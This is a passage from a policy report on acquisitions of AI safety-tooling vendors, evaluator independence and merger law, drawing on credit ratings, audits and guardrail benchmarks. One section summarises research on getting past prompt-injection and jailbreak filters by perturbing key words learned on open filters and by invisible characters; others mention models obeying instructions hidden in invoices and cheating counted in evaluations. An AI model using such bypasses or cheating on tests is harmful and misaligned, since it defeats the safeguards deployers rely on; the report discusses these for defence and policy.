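Phoenix, Arize's free monitoring tool, has changed least. Daws (2026) reported on 2 October that Dynatrace had completed its acquisition of Arize. Arize's (2026) release log shows 17 releases in the 50 days after that date and 19 in the 50 days before it. A three-week gap in November was the longest since at least March 2024, but it ended with a major new version. According to Arize, new features in October let users try models from Google, Meta and Anthropic, which fits with Dynatrace having no model of its own to promote.

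Phoenix's licence protects users less than its reputation for openness suggests. Arize calls Phoenix "a fully open-source platform" and lets anyone run it free on their own servers, but the Elastic License forbids anyone from offering the software to others as a hosted service. For that reason the competitor Langfuse calls Phoenix "source-available", meaning that people can read and use the code, but under terms not approved by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source. Arize also warns that patents cover parts of the code. A bank that uses Phoenix could fork it for its own use without much trouble, but a startup that wanted to make a living from maintaining the fork couldn't sell it as a hosted service, which would be the most obvious source of income.

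Dynatrace said it "intends to support Phoenix" and told users that nothing would change immediately, but it did not commit to keeping the current licence.

### Nessus, Metasploit and VirusTotal

Security software has been through this before, and three older tools had very different fates.

Nessus, which scans computers for known weaknesses, began in 1998 as a free program by Renaud Deraison. In 2005 his company, Tenable, closed the code of the next version, although no one had bought the company. Tenable complained that competitors were selling products built on its code while outsiders contributed almost nothing to the scanning engine. The old version stayed open, and volunteers forked it as OpenVAS.

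The OpenVAS fork could copy Nessus's engine, but a scanner finds only the weaknesses it has checks for, and thousands of new ones appear each year. OpenVAS survived largely because a German company, Greenbone, formed in 2008 to build a business on it. Greenbone gives away a basic set of new checks and sells a fuller one. Germany's cybersecurity agency also helped. Nessus remained more successful commercially, but users who didn't want to pay Tenable for it had an alternative.

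Users of Metasploit, a toolkit for testing defences by breaking into systems, fared better after its sale. The security company Rapid7 bought it in 2009, hired its creator, HD Moore, and kept the framework free under a permissive licence, then built paid editions on top of it. Rapid7 dropped a free edition with a graphical interface in 2019, but the framework is still open 17 years after the purchase.

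VirusTotal, which has never been open source, is a website where anyone can upload a suspicious file and scan it with dozens of antivirus products. Google bought it in 2012 and kept the basic service free. In 2016, VirusTotal stopped supplying antivirus results to security companies that didn't contribute a scanner of their own, which hurt some startups that had relied on those results. Automated lookups are now free only for non-commercial use, up to 500 a day. Nobody could respond by forking VirusTotal, because its value lies in the uploads and in its agreements with antivirus companies.

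Nessus and Metasploit differed mainly in how much their owners needed outside contributors. Many people outside Rapid7 wrote attack modules for Metasploit, and they would probably have stopped if Rapid7 had closed its source code. Tenable had few such contributors to lose. Rapid7 could also charge for extra features without competing against its own free tool, whereas Tenable saw rivals selling its code. VirusTotal's users had no legal right to a copy of anything important, so they depended entirely on Google's terms. Those terms did have a defensible purpose, since the companies Google cut off had been using other vendors' work without contributing anything in return.

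By that standard, Phoenix is weaker than it looks from its release log. Arize describes it as a "stadium project", one that a handful of engineers build and thousands of developers depend on. Dynatrace could close future versions and lose few contributors, as Tenable did. But it would lose some goodwill, and because Phoenix brings in developers who may later pay for the full platform, Dynatrace has some of the same motive as Rapid7 to keep the tool open.

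Promptfoo could become another Metasploit if OpenAI sells Frontier partly through Promptfoo's free tests. A guardrail that learns from attacks on its customers is more like VirusTotal. Its owner could publish the code and even the weights but keep the data on new attacks, which will matter most next month.

OpenVAS also shows that a good fork is expensive. Suppose two engineers and enough computing to retrain a guardrail cost $600,000 a year. A hundred banks could cover that with $6,000 each, a trivial sum for a bank, but each would rather let the other 99 pay. Greenbone avoided this problem by selling something that non-payers couldn't get. Somebody could try the same with a fork of Promptfoo or Guardrails AI.

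### How good are the free guardrails?

Free and open tools are a useful fallback only if they work reasonably well. PINT, which tests how well filters detect prompt injection, is one of the few public comparisons to cover both free and commercial filters. Lakera, which Check Point has since bought, created it from 4,314 inputs in English and other languages, including attacks, ordinary chats and documents, and harmless text that looks suspicious. The score is the average of the share of attacks a filter catches and the share of harmless inputs it lets through.

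| Filter | Type | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | Commercial | 5% |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Commercial | 11% |
| Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield | Commercial | 11% |
| LLM Guard's prompt-injection model | Free | 21% |
| Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Free | 21% |
| Google's Model Armor | Commercial | 30% |

These results date from 2025, and newer filters may do better. Lakera also tested its own product and keeps the test inputs secret, so outsiders can't check whether the test happens to suit that product. Google's poor result is more interesting than Lakera's good one because it shows that paying for a filter doesn't guarantee a better one.

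If a 21% error rate applied equally to attacks and harmless messages, a bank with 10,000 genuine messages a day would block 2,100 of them. A higher threshold would block fewer genuine messages but let more fake invoices through. At least against prompt injection, free filters of this quality are better than nothing during an emergency but a poor long-term replacement for the best commercial ones.

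Guardrails AI launched something broader in February 2025, an index that compared 24 guardrails across six kinds of risk (described in an early announcement by the company). Comparisons like this also need regular updates, and the people who made this one now work for Harvey.

Openness can also help attackers. *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch et al., 2025) describes attacks on six filters, including Microsoft's and Meta's. In some cases, every attack got through. The researchers also used models whose workings they could examine to find the words that mattered most in an attack, then changed those words to fool filters they couldn't examine. So an attacker can practise on a free filter before trying a closed one. But keeping filters closed didn't protect them from simpler tricks, such as invisible characters.

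Openness also helps defenders. Pakzad (2026) notes in *From Evaluation to Guardrails* that companies used to keep most guardrails private, so outsiders saw only unexplained refusals. Pakzad's team at Mozilla.ai tested guardrails on conversations about refugees and asylum, and found that they scored answers differently when the same policy was written in Farsi rather than English. This resembles the bank's problem with Welsh. Filters that only read text also approved claims they couldn't check, such as a claim that a charity existed. A bank can test a commercial filter too, but researchers who aren't customers can test an open one, publish the faults they find and sometimes fix them.

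### Which risks openness reduces

Openness protects users mainly by keeping a tool available. The bank can save a copy of the code and weights and run them on its own servers while it looks for something better, which Humanloop's customers couldn't do. Common interfaces such as Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail make the search quicker by letting a developer swap one filter for another without rewriting the application. Openness helps much less in frontier evaluation, because a licence for Inspect doesn't give evaluators access to an unreleased model.

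Openness can reduce bias if someone checks the results. Anyone can rerun a public test, but few people do. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 102,000 published results for EvalEval and found that 98% of model-test pairs had scores from only one party. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 52% of cases. Most of those gaps probably come from different settings rather than dishonesty, but it is hard to tell because reports often omit the settings. When a developer and an outsider had both reported the same measure, the outsiders had filled in 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers none.

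A free licence protects users least against neglect, and free tools may be more prone to neglect than paid ones. A security company that buys a vendor will hear complaints and lose customers if it neglects the paid product, but most users of the free one only cost it money to support. An open licence does let those users take over maintenance. For a bank, that means keeping an engineer who knows the code, or paying a company like Greenbone, before the last release.

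## Would more competition make evaluators more honest?

Only a handful of organisations can test an unreleased frontier model, but having more of them might not make evaluators more honest. An evaluator's customer is usually the lab whose model it judges, and the lab may prefer a lenient evaluator to a good one. Bad evaluators may therefore not lose customers to better ones the way bad suppliers do in most markets.

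Labs will soon have more auditors to choose from. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. The agreement is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). If the deadline attracts dozens of new auditors, they will be competing for the approval of six clients. Brundage and colleagues warn that this sort of competition can turn auditing into "rubber stamping".

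### Shopping for a verdict

Suppose a lab has an unsafe model, and each evaluator is honest but has an independent 20% chance of missing the problem. If the lab hires one evaluator, it has a 20% chance of a clean verdict. If it hires two and publishes only the verdict it prefers, the chance rises to 36% (1 − 0.8²). This is verdict shopping, and each extra evaluator raises the chance further.

The table shows how often the unsafe model gets through under three different rules:

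| Evaluators available | Lab publishes its favourite verdict | A lottery picks one evaluator | Every evaluator must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 20% | 4% |
| 3 | 49% | 20% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 67% | 20% | 0.03% |

Adding evaluators makes the public less safe under the first rule and much safer under the last. But if each evaluator also wrongly fails 20% of safe models, five evaluators would block about two-thirds of them under the last rule. The calculation assumes evaluators make their mistakes independently. If they all run the same flawed test, a second evaluation adds very little under any rule.

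A lab can seek a favorable verdict without commissioning several tests, by learning which evaluators are lenient and hiring one of them. Evaluators who notice this have a reason to become more lenient. No public evidence shows that a lab has suppressed a bad verdict, but a lab with the right to block publication could keep outsiders from learning of one.

### What an honest evaluator has to lose

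*Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) studies when a certifier paid by sellers can be trusted. It models a series of producers who each sell one item, whose quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Buyers can't see the quality until they have used the item, so without certification every item sells for the average, 0.5.

A certifier can measure an item's quality at a cost *c* and announce it for a price *p*. Producers with a quality above 2*p* buy this service. The rest sell uncertified items for *p*, the average quality of what remains, so each would pay up to 1 − *p* for a false certificate of perfect quality. The certifier stays honest if

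λ(1 − *p*) ≤ [δ ÷ (1 − δ)] × (1 − 2*p*)(*p* − *c*)

The left side is the value of the bribe to the certifier. Secret payments can be awkward, so λ, which is at most 1, is the fraction of the bribe that the certifier can enjoy. The right side is the profit from all future honest work, which the certifier loses if it cheats. A dollar of profit in the next period is worth δ dollars today, and a more patient certifier has a higher δ.

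If tests cost nothing and bribes lose none of their value, honesty is possible only when δ is at least 0.854. If two certifiers split the work equally at the same price, each would have half as much to lose, and δ would have to be at least 0.921. Strausz concludes that honest certification is a natural monopoly, meaning one supplier can provide it more cheaply than several. When certifiers in the model compete on price, they undercut each other until only one remains.

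Strausz also finds that honesty may require a higher price than the one a monopolist would choose for profit. In the example just given, the higher price only lowers the minimum δ from 0.857 to 0.854.

The result depends on three strong assumptions: the certifier's test is perfect, buyers always discover a false certificate, and they never trust that certifier again. Stolper notes that in a growing number of other models, certifiers do sell inflated certificates. For frontier AI, the assumption that buyers always find out is the least realistic. If an evaluator wrongly reports that a model can't help someone make a pathogen, the report will look correct until someone tries to make one with the model's help.

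Suppose honest work for the labs earns evaluators $6 million a year in total profit, which they share equally. At a discount rate of 10%, all the future profit is worth $60 million today. A lab hints that a clean verdict would bring an evaluator $10 million of other business.

| Evaluators sharing the work | Expected loss from cheating if exposure is certain | Expected loss if the chance of exposure is 25% |
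|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60m | $15m |
| 2 | $30m | $7.5m |
| 5 | $12m | $3m |
| 10 | $6m | $1.5m |

If exposure is certain, five evaluators can all stay honest, but ten can't. If the chance of exposure is only one in four, even two evaluators would gain by cheating. Making mistakes easier to detect could therefore promote honesty as much as limiting the number of evaluators.

Strausz's model also explains why producers might want an outside certifier. A certifier risks losing the future business of every producer, but only one producer at a time can offer it a bribe. This advantage is large when 100 producers take turns selling, because they could vouch for themselves only if δ were at least 0.996. With three producers that threshold is 0.874, barely above the certifier's threshold of 0.854, and with two it is 0.816, so they would need no certifier. There are only a few frontier labs, so an evaluator's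 reputation benefits less from this advantage than that of a consumer testing laboratory with many clients.

The model fits some evaluators badly. METR takes no fees from labs, so a new competitor wouldn't reduce its profits. But it could still lose donors, staff and access to AI models, which may matter to it just as much.

### When the client can hide a bad rating

Credit rating agencies grade the risk that a borrower will fail to repay a debt. The borrower, called the issuer, usually pays for the rating, and investors read it for free. This makes rating agencies one of the closer parallels to paid AI evaluators.

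*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) compares a market with one rating agency to a market with two. Each agency receives an imperfect signal of whether an investment is good or bad. The issuer sees the proposed rating and pays only if it wants the agency to publish it. An agency that inflates a rating may lose future business if the investment fails. Some investors understand these conflicts of interest, but others take any published rating at face value.

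Two agencies produce a worse outcome than one, even if both tell the truth. When they disagree, the issuer can publish the good rating and hide the bad one, and trusting investors then buy too much. With only one agency, the issuer can hide a bad rating but has no good one to publish instead.

Competition helps in one case, when a single agency would inflate its ratings but two would tell the truth. This requires that few investors are trusting and that a second rating adds little to the first. In a two-period version, where the model itself determines how much future business an agency could lose, this case disappears and one agency always does better than two.

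The problem arises because an issuer can make payment depend on the rating and hide ratings it dislikes. If the issuer has to pay in advance, whatever the rating, agencies no longer have a reason to inflate it, but the issuer can still suppress it. Requiring publication of every rating prevents this. An agency that has already been paid may do careless work, though, so Bolton and colleagues also want someone to check its methods. For AI, compulsory publication would require system cards to list every outside evaluation the lab had commissioned, including the embarrassing ones.

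Wang and Xu (2015) reach a similar conclusion with another model. More competition makes ratings less accurate when issuers pay, but it reduces rating inflation when agencies can also publish unrequested ratings. Every agency tells the truth when a third party pays. Evaluators can already publish unrequested verdicts on released models, and more competition there seems much less risky than competition for contracts to test unreleased ones.

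### What happened when Fitch grew

For decades, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the rating of American companies' bonds. A third agency, Fitch, then expanded through mergers. In the median industry, Fitch's share of bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, which let economists measure how competition affected ratings. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, compared ratings across industries from 1995 to 2006. They tested whether the two older agencies' ratings changed more where Fitch gained more business. They controlled for differences between industries and for changes that affected all industries in the same year.

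The older agencies' ratings became more generous as Fitch's market share grew, though the effect on individual bonds was small. A typical increase in Fitch's share (one standard deviation) raised the rating of about one bond in 17 by a single step. Ratings also became less informative. Their relationship with bond yields, the returns investors demand for taking a risk, was about a third weaker where Fitch's share was high than where it was low.

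Where Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with its safer, "investment grade" ratings. Where Fitch's share was high, they were 2.2 times as likely, so investors would have found it much harder to tell risky companies from safe ones using the ratings. These figures come from one version of the analysis, so they are better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its exact size.

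Becker and Milbourn found almost no link between Fitch's market share and an industry's borrowing or profits, so Fitch probably didn't just grow where credit was booming. Companies' accounts predicted defaults just as well in industries where Fitch was strong, which suggests that defaults there hadn't become harder to predict.

Verdict shopping doesn't explain the results either. Moody's and S&P rated nearly every American corporate bond whether or not the issuer paid, so an issuer couldn't escape a bad rating by going to Fitch. Becker and Milbourn think it more likely that competition reduced the agencies' future profits and so weakened their incentive to protect their reputations, which is close to Strausz's explanation.

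Later research disputes the finding. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examined Fitch's growth, accounting differently for hidden differences between industries, and found no relationship between its market share and the ratings. A study of governments' credit ratings from 2000 to 2016, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, found that the effect depended on the competitor. Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. The study also found that regulatory pressure weakened the temptation to inflate ratings.

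Competition has improved judgements in other markets. Becker and Milbourn cite research on insurance companies' ratings, which became more informative when S&P entered a market that had only one agency. They also cite evidence that competition improves equity analysts' forecasts of how companies' shares will perform. Investors pay for the analysts' work indirectly, and the forecasts are soon proved right or wrong. By contrast, the company that issues a bond pays for its rating, and the bond may take 10 or 20 years to mature.

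Frontier evaluation is more like bond rating on both points. But Moody's can rate ordinary corporate bonds from a company's public accounts, while nobody can properly test an unreleased model without the lab's help. Complicated mortgage investments are a closer match, because their issuers could avoid a rating by withholding information.

Those investments also had few sellers. In one sample that Bolton and colleagues cite, 12 firms arranged 80% of the deals based on risky mortgages. They also cite a study by He, Qian and Strahan, which found that among mortgage investments issued during the boom of 2004 to 2006, those from large issuers later performed worse than those from small issuers. This suggests that agencies had been more generous to their most valuable clients, and every frontier lab is a valuable client to its evaluators.

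### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best experiment on paid auditors took place in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, the state has required heavily polluting factories to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollution in the air and wastewater, and sends a report to the state regulator.

Auditors were plentiful, with 42 firms working in the trial's first year alone. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one at a textile factory cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were evidently making up numbers. The rules already barred a firm from auditing the same factory more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban dishonest auditors, but the reports were still unreliable.

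*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial, run with the regulator, that covered 473 factories. About half of them, chosen at random, entered a new system. The researchers randomly assigned each of these factories an auditor, whom they paid 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors whose measurements came closest to these back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

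Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings fell just below it. For particulates, a harmful form of air pollution, the auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit, when 59% did, according to a summary by Duflo and colleagues. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from choosing better firms.

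Factories in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of factories in the old system. A few very dirty factories account for part of the difference, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the researchers cap the most extreme readings. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and among the worst polluters. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

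The trial tested four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. Duflo and colleagues doubt that some of the changes would work alone. Higher pay without back-checks, for instance, might just give auditors more money for the same false reports. Gujarat's regulator was convinced enough to start changing its rules, according to 3ie, which supported the research.

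The trial kept the market's existing audit firms and changed who chose them, who paid them and who checked their work. It shows that auditors can be very dishonest even in a market with dozens of competitors, and that their reports can improve without a change in the number of firms. It doesn't show what would have happened with only three auditors.

Some of this would apply quite well to AI. A factory's wastewater changes daily, but a lab can save an exact copy of a model, so a second evaluator could repeat a test under nearly the same conditions. The lab would have to give both evaluators access, and the second would need the first one's settings. Back-checks would also expose honest mistakes, such as a faulty test environment.

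A broader verdict is harder to check. Gujarat's auditors compared a measurement with a legal limit, but frontier AI has few agreed limits. METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. A second evaluator could check the arithmetic and still disagree about which figure to use. A bonus for accuracy would be even harder to design, because nobody knows how likely a given model is to cause a catastrophe.

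Random assignment also needs enough qualified evaluators. If only two organisations can test a model for biological risks, a lab will soon know both very well. More evaluators would help here, as long as the labs didn't choose among them.

Gujarat's factories cleaned up because the regulator could punish them. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the factory or cut off its utilities in over 70% of cases. A truthful report changes a lab's behaviour only if somebody acts on it. The White House agreement is nonbinding, so pressure on a lab that ignored its auditor would have to come from customers, a court or some other law.

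### Arthur Andersen and the Big Four

The collapse of Arthur Andersen shows both the danger of a conflicted auditor and the harm of losing one. Andersen was Enron's consultant as well as its auditor, so it had a lot to lose by objecting to the accounts. Accenture, which began as Andersen's consulting arm and separated from it before the scandal, now has a similar mix of interests at Anthropic.

The scandal destroyed Andersen in 2002, and its clients around the world had to find another auditor. The five large international accounting firms became the Big Four: Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. A multinational company that bought consulting from one of them and had fallen out with another could have only two realistic choices of auditor.

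In the same year, the United States passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to companies they audit. Strausz objects that if future profits keep a certifier honest, taking away some of its business could make it more willing to cheat. That may be true of work for other clients, but Andersen's consulting for Enron gave it a reason to go easy on Enron, so a ban removes much of the temptation along with the profit.

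Andersen's fate looks like the punishment in Strausz's model, in which a certifier that cheats loses everything. But the threat becomes less believable when few firms remain. In 2005 KPMG admitted selling illegal tax shelters, and American prosecutors agreed to defer criminal charges in a deal that cost the firm $456 million. Many observers thought the government feared turning the Big Four into a Big Three. Strausz's monopolist would be in an even stronger position, because its customers could punish it only by doing without certification.

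The same problem could arise sooner in AI, where some kinds of test have only one or two suppliers. If a lab's only biology evaluator did careless work, the lab might have to keep using it or release the next model without an outside test. A second evaluator would make it practical to drop the first, but it would need funding while it had little work and would have to be good enough to take over at short notice.

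## Can competition law deal with these acquisitions?

A competition authority might be able to stop a lab from buying the only company that can test models for a particular danger. But it would have to hear about the deal in time, and in most countries companies don't have to report small purchases.

### Which deals companies must report

In the United States, companies must report large deals to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department before completing them. Since 17 February 2026, the minimum deal value for reporting has been $133.9 million, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Deals worth between that and $535.5 million must be reported only if the two companies are also big enough to meet a "size-of-persons" test, according to DLA Piper's *FTC announces 2026 HSR thresholds*. A software startup with few assets can fail that test, so its sale could go unreported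 even at $200 million.

OpenAI didn't disclose what it paid for Promptfoo. To reach the threshold, it would have had to pay 56% more than the last known valuation of $86 million (also reported by BusinessGhana), or 13% more than the higher estimate of $119 million. Buyers often pay such premiums, but Promptfoo may have been too small to meet the second test. American merger filings are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI made one.

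Nine of the 11 vendor sales with an announced or reported price were above $133.9 million, all but Apex Security and Dreadnode. After a filing, the agencies usually have 30 days to decide whether to demand more documents, known as a second request. If they do, they get another 30 days once the companies have complied, and then must either allow the deal or sue to block it, according to Mondaq. Dynatrace completed its purchase of Arize within about two months of agreeing to it, which suggests that the agencies didn't make a second request.

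The agencies can also challenge a deal that nobody had to report, even after it closes. By then, though, the buyer may have merged the code into its own products and reassigned the engineers.

### The case against a purchase like Promptfoo

The main American guidance is the 2023 merger guidelines, which FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson kept in force when he took over in 2025. To judge a vertical acquisition, officials look at the market for the tool and the market in which the buyer competes with companies that depend on the tool. For Promptfoo, the first market would be tools for testing AI applications, and the second would be AI models. Officials then ask whether the buyer could harm its rivals by withholding the tool or making it worse, and whether it would profit from doing so.

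The case is stronger if the first market is narrow. Promptfoo may have a large share of the free programs that compare several labs' models, but a much smaller share of everything a bank could use to test an agent. Under the guidelines, officials generally infer that a company has or is approaching monopoly power over a tool if its share is above 50%. Like an HHI, that share would be hard to calculate because sales figures are missing, especially for free software.

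A case against OpenAI would probably fail because OpenAI lacks the ability to do much harm. A bank can test Claude with Inspect or one of Promptfoo's competitors, so Anthropic wouldn't suffer much if Promptfoo stopped supporting Claude. The evidence on motive might be stronger. Officials would do something like the earlier foreclosure calculation, but they could demand OpenAI's own forecasts instead of using assumed numbers. They could also consider what the buyer did after earlier purchases, and OpenAI's record with Statsig and Neptune wouldn't help it.

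The case against an acquisition would be much easier to make if a lab bought the only good supplier of tests for biological risk. Rival labs might have to delay their models if customers or the law required an outside assessment and nobody else could provide it. But such a supplier might have 20 staff and very little revenue, so the sale could easily fall below every reporting threshold.

Merger law also covers only some of the concerns about these deals. To block one, an authority has to show a likely loss of competition, which can mean lower quality as well as higher prices. A lab that buys a guardrail with ten good substitutes and lets it decay probably hasn't broken competition law. Merger law is even less suited to dealing with biased verdicts, because the people they mislead are often members of the public who never bought anything from the evaluator.

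### Hiring the team instead

A lab can often avoid a filing by hiring a startup's best people and licensing its technology, which some lawyers call "reverse acquihiring" (Mintz, 2026). The American filing rules apply to purchases of shares, assets and similar interests. Hiring employees isn't such a purchase, and taking a non-exclusive licence generally isn't either, because the startup can still license the same code to others. The startup still legally exists, but it has lost the people who knew how to improve its product.

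The law on hiring teams matters even more for evaluators than for vendors. METR is a nonprofit, so nobody can buy shares in it, but a lab could offer jobs to all of its staff. That law is therefore the part of merger control most likely to affect frontier evaluation, and it is also the least settled.

In January 2026, FTC chief Ferguson said the agency was "beginning to examine these acqui-hires" to see whether companies were using them to avoid merger review, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026). Stocktwits' *US FTC To Reportedly Closely Review Big Tech Talent Deals From Startups* reports that he blamed the Biden administration's aggressive enforcement for driving companies to this workaround. In February, three Democratic senators urged regulators to investigate deals by Meta, Google and Nvidia that they called "de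 facto" mergers (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren, Wyden, Blumenthal Call on Federal Regulators to Investigate Meta, Google, NVIDIA*, 2026).

The most advanced investigation is into a deal between Nvidia and Groq, a chip startup. In December 2025 Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology and hired its founder and several other executives. The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured the deal to avoid scrutiny, according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026), which puts the price at $17 billion. Warren and Blumenthal (2026) put it at $20 billion in a letter to Nvidia. If the department won a case against Nvidia, labs would have to think harder before structuring deals this way. But officials who spent a year or more on a deal that size may have little time for one worth a few million dollars.

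### Europe and Britain

The European Commission decides which mergers to review mainly by the companies' sales. Under its main test, the companies need combined worldwide sales of more than €5 billion, and at least two of them need sales of more than €250 million each in the EU. Promptfoo's EU sales were far below €250 million.

For a few years the Commission got round this by encouraging national authorities to refer small but important deals to it, even when those authorities had no power to review the deals. It did this when Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, was buying Grail, a developer of cancer tests with no sales in Europe. This was a vertical acquisition, like an AI lab buying a test that its rivals use, because Grail's rivals needed Illumina's machines. In September 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a national authority can't refer a deal it has no power to review.

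The Commission now depends on national laws, which vary a lot. Italy, Denmark and Ireland are among the countries whose authorities can call in some deals below the usual thresholds. Germany and Austria also have thresholds based on price, €400 million and €200 million respectively, which apply if the startup does enough business there. A lab could therefore face a review if its target has customers in Italy, but avoid one if all the target's customers are in a country without such powers.

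Two recent reviews show how the European Commission might assess the purchase of a testing tool. Italy called in Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, whose software allocates work among AI chips, and referred it to the Commission. The Commission cleared the deal without conditions in December 2024 after finding that customers had credible alternatives. In February 2026 it also cleared, without conditions, Google's purchase of Wiz, whose security software works on rival companies' clouds as well as Google's. The Commission would probably have cleared the purchase of Promptfoo just as easily, since Promptfoo also works with rivals' products and has many substitutes.

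The European Commission's main guidelines for vertical deals date from 2008. Officials using them ask whether the merged firm would have the ability and incentive to shut out rivals, much as American officials do. The Commission published draft replacements in April 2026, and the American think tank TechFreedom (2026) cites the draft as a model for thinking about innovation.

Britain has the most flexible system of the three. Companies don't have to notify the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), but it can investigate if the target has British sales above £100 million or if the deal gives the companies a combined share of at least 25% of some product or service. Since January 2025 it can also investigate if one company has a 33% share and British sales above £350 million, and the other has some link to Britain. This newer test doesn't require the two companies to compete, so it could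 cover a large lab's purchase of a tiny vendor. The CMA normally has four months to act after a completed deal becomes public, and that period has probably passed for Promptfoo.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and the European Commission have both accepted that hiring a team can amount to a merger. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a chatbot company, and licensed its models. The CMA decided that this counted as a merger, then cleared it because Inflection wasn't much of a competitor. The Commission also considered it a merger, but dropped the matter when the countries that had referred it withdrew their requests after the Illumina judgment. In March 2025 the CMA decided that it had no power to review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, since Microsoft hadn't gained control. So a lab could face a British investigation if it took over an evaluator's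 whole staff, but might not if it only became the evaluator's largest funder.

No authority in the United States, the EU or Britain appears to have opened a public investigation into the purchase of a safety-tooling vendor. Officials may have reviewed some of the larger deals during the ordinary waiting period and found nothing worth pursuing.

### What an authority could demand

If an authority found a problem, it could try to block the deal or make the buyer accept conditions. A monitoring trustee often checks that the buyer complies. The buyer pays the trustee, but the authority approves the appointment and receives the reports. This avoids some of the problems that arise when labs both choose and pay their evaluators.

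| Remedy | Who would check | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking the deal | The authority and the courts | The lab hires the engineers instead |
| Open licence for the code | Anyone who reads the public code | New attack data and hosted services stay private |
| Equal access for rival models | A trustee, helped by complaints from rival labs | Support arrives on time but works badly |
| Data firewall | A trustee who can inspect system logs and interview staff | Employees remember what they saw when they change teams |
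| Commitment to maintain the code | A trustee with technical help | The owner publishes trivial updates, or the commitment expires |

The closest precedent is Google's purchase of ITA Software in 2011. ITA made software that travel websites used to search for flights, and Google planned to launch a flight search of its own. The Justice Department allowed the deal on condition that Google kept licensing the software to those websites, spent about as much on developing it as ITA had, and kept the websites' confidential data away from its own travel team. The conditions lasted five years. In 2018, about 18 months after they expired, Google shut down a version of the software it had offered to smaller developers.

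Similar terms for Promptfoo could require OpenAI to support a rival's new model within, say, five days of getting access to it. Compliance would be easy to check in the public code, but harder in Frontier, where only OpenAI and the trustee could see how well the tests worked. OpenAI would also need protection from a rival that withheld its model and then complained about the delay.

A firewall is the weakest of the five, at least for attack data. If an engineer learns that Claude obeys instructions hidden in a certain kind of invoice, nobody can prove a year later that this knowledge didn't influence OpenAI's next model. Keeping the data on customers' machines, as the free version of Promptfoo largely does, is much safer than trusting the owner not to look at it.

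The best combination of remedies for a tool like Promptfoo is probably an open licence and a commitment to maintain the code. If the owner breaks the commitment, users can fork the code. The commitment would need to specify the work, such as retraining a guardrail every month on new attacks and publishing its error rate, because an owner could meet a quota of releases with trivial changes. For an evaluator of unreleased models, blocking the deal makes more sense, because licensing its code would not give rival labs access to its staff or preserve its independence.

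### Would strict review scare off investors?

The prospect of a buyout helps startups raise money, so strict review could mean fewer new safety companies. Nvidia defended the Groq deal partly by saying it would "reward entrepreneurs".

A long review can hurt the company being acquired. Amazon gave up its purchase of iRobot, which makes robot vacuum cleaners, in January 2024 after opposition from the European Commission. iRobot immediately cut about 31% of its staff and filed for bankruptcy in December 2025. Regulators also caused Adobe's $20 billion purchase of Figma, a design software company, to collapse in 2023, but Figma listed on the stock market in 2025 at nearly the same value. A safety startup with a year's cash seems closer to iRobot's position than to Figma's.

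The size of the effect depends on which buyers face strict review. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a security company would pay $200 million for a typical vendor and a lab would pay $300 million. Labs made one of the 18 purchases listed earlier, so the average price would be about $206 million. If regulators banned labs from buying, the average would fall by less than 3%, to $200 million, which wouldn't discourage many investors. Blocking security companies as well would discourage far more, and there is much less reason to do it.

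Even if labs are a startup's only likely buyers, as with Neptune, an authority could review only the few deals that threaten a scarce kind of test. Officials could help investors by explaining in advance which deals they would review.

### When labs want to cooperate

Competition law could also do harm by discouraging labs from sharing safety tools or jointly paying for evaluators. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some of these agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal regardless of the justification. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

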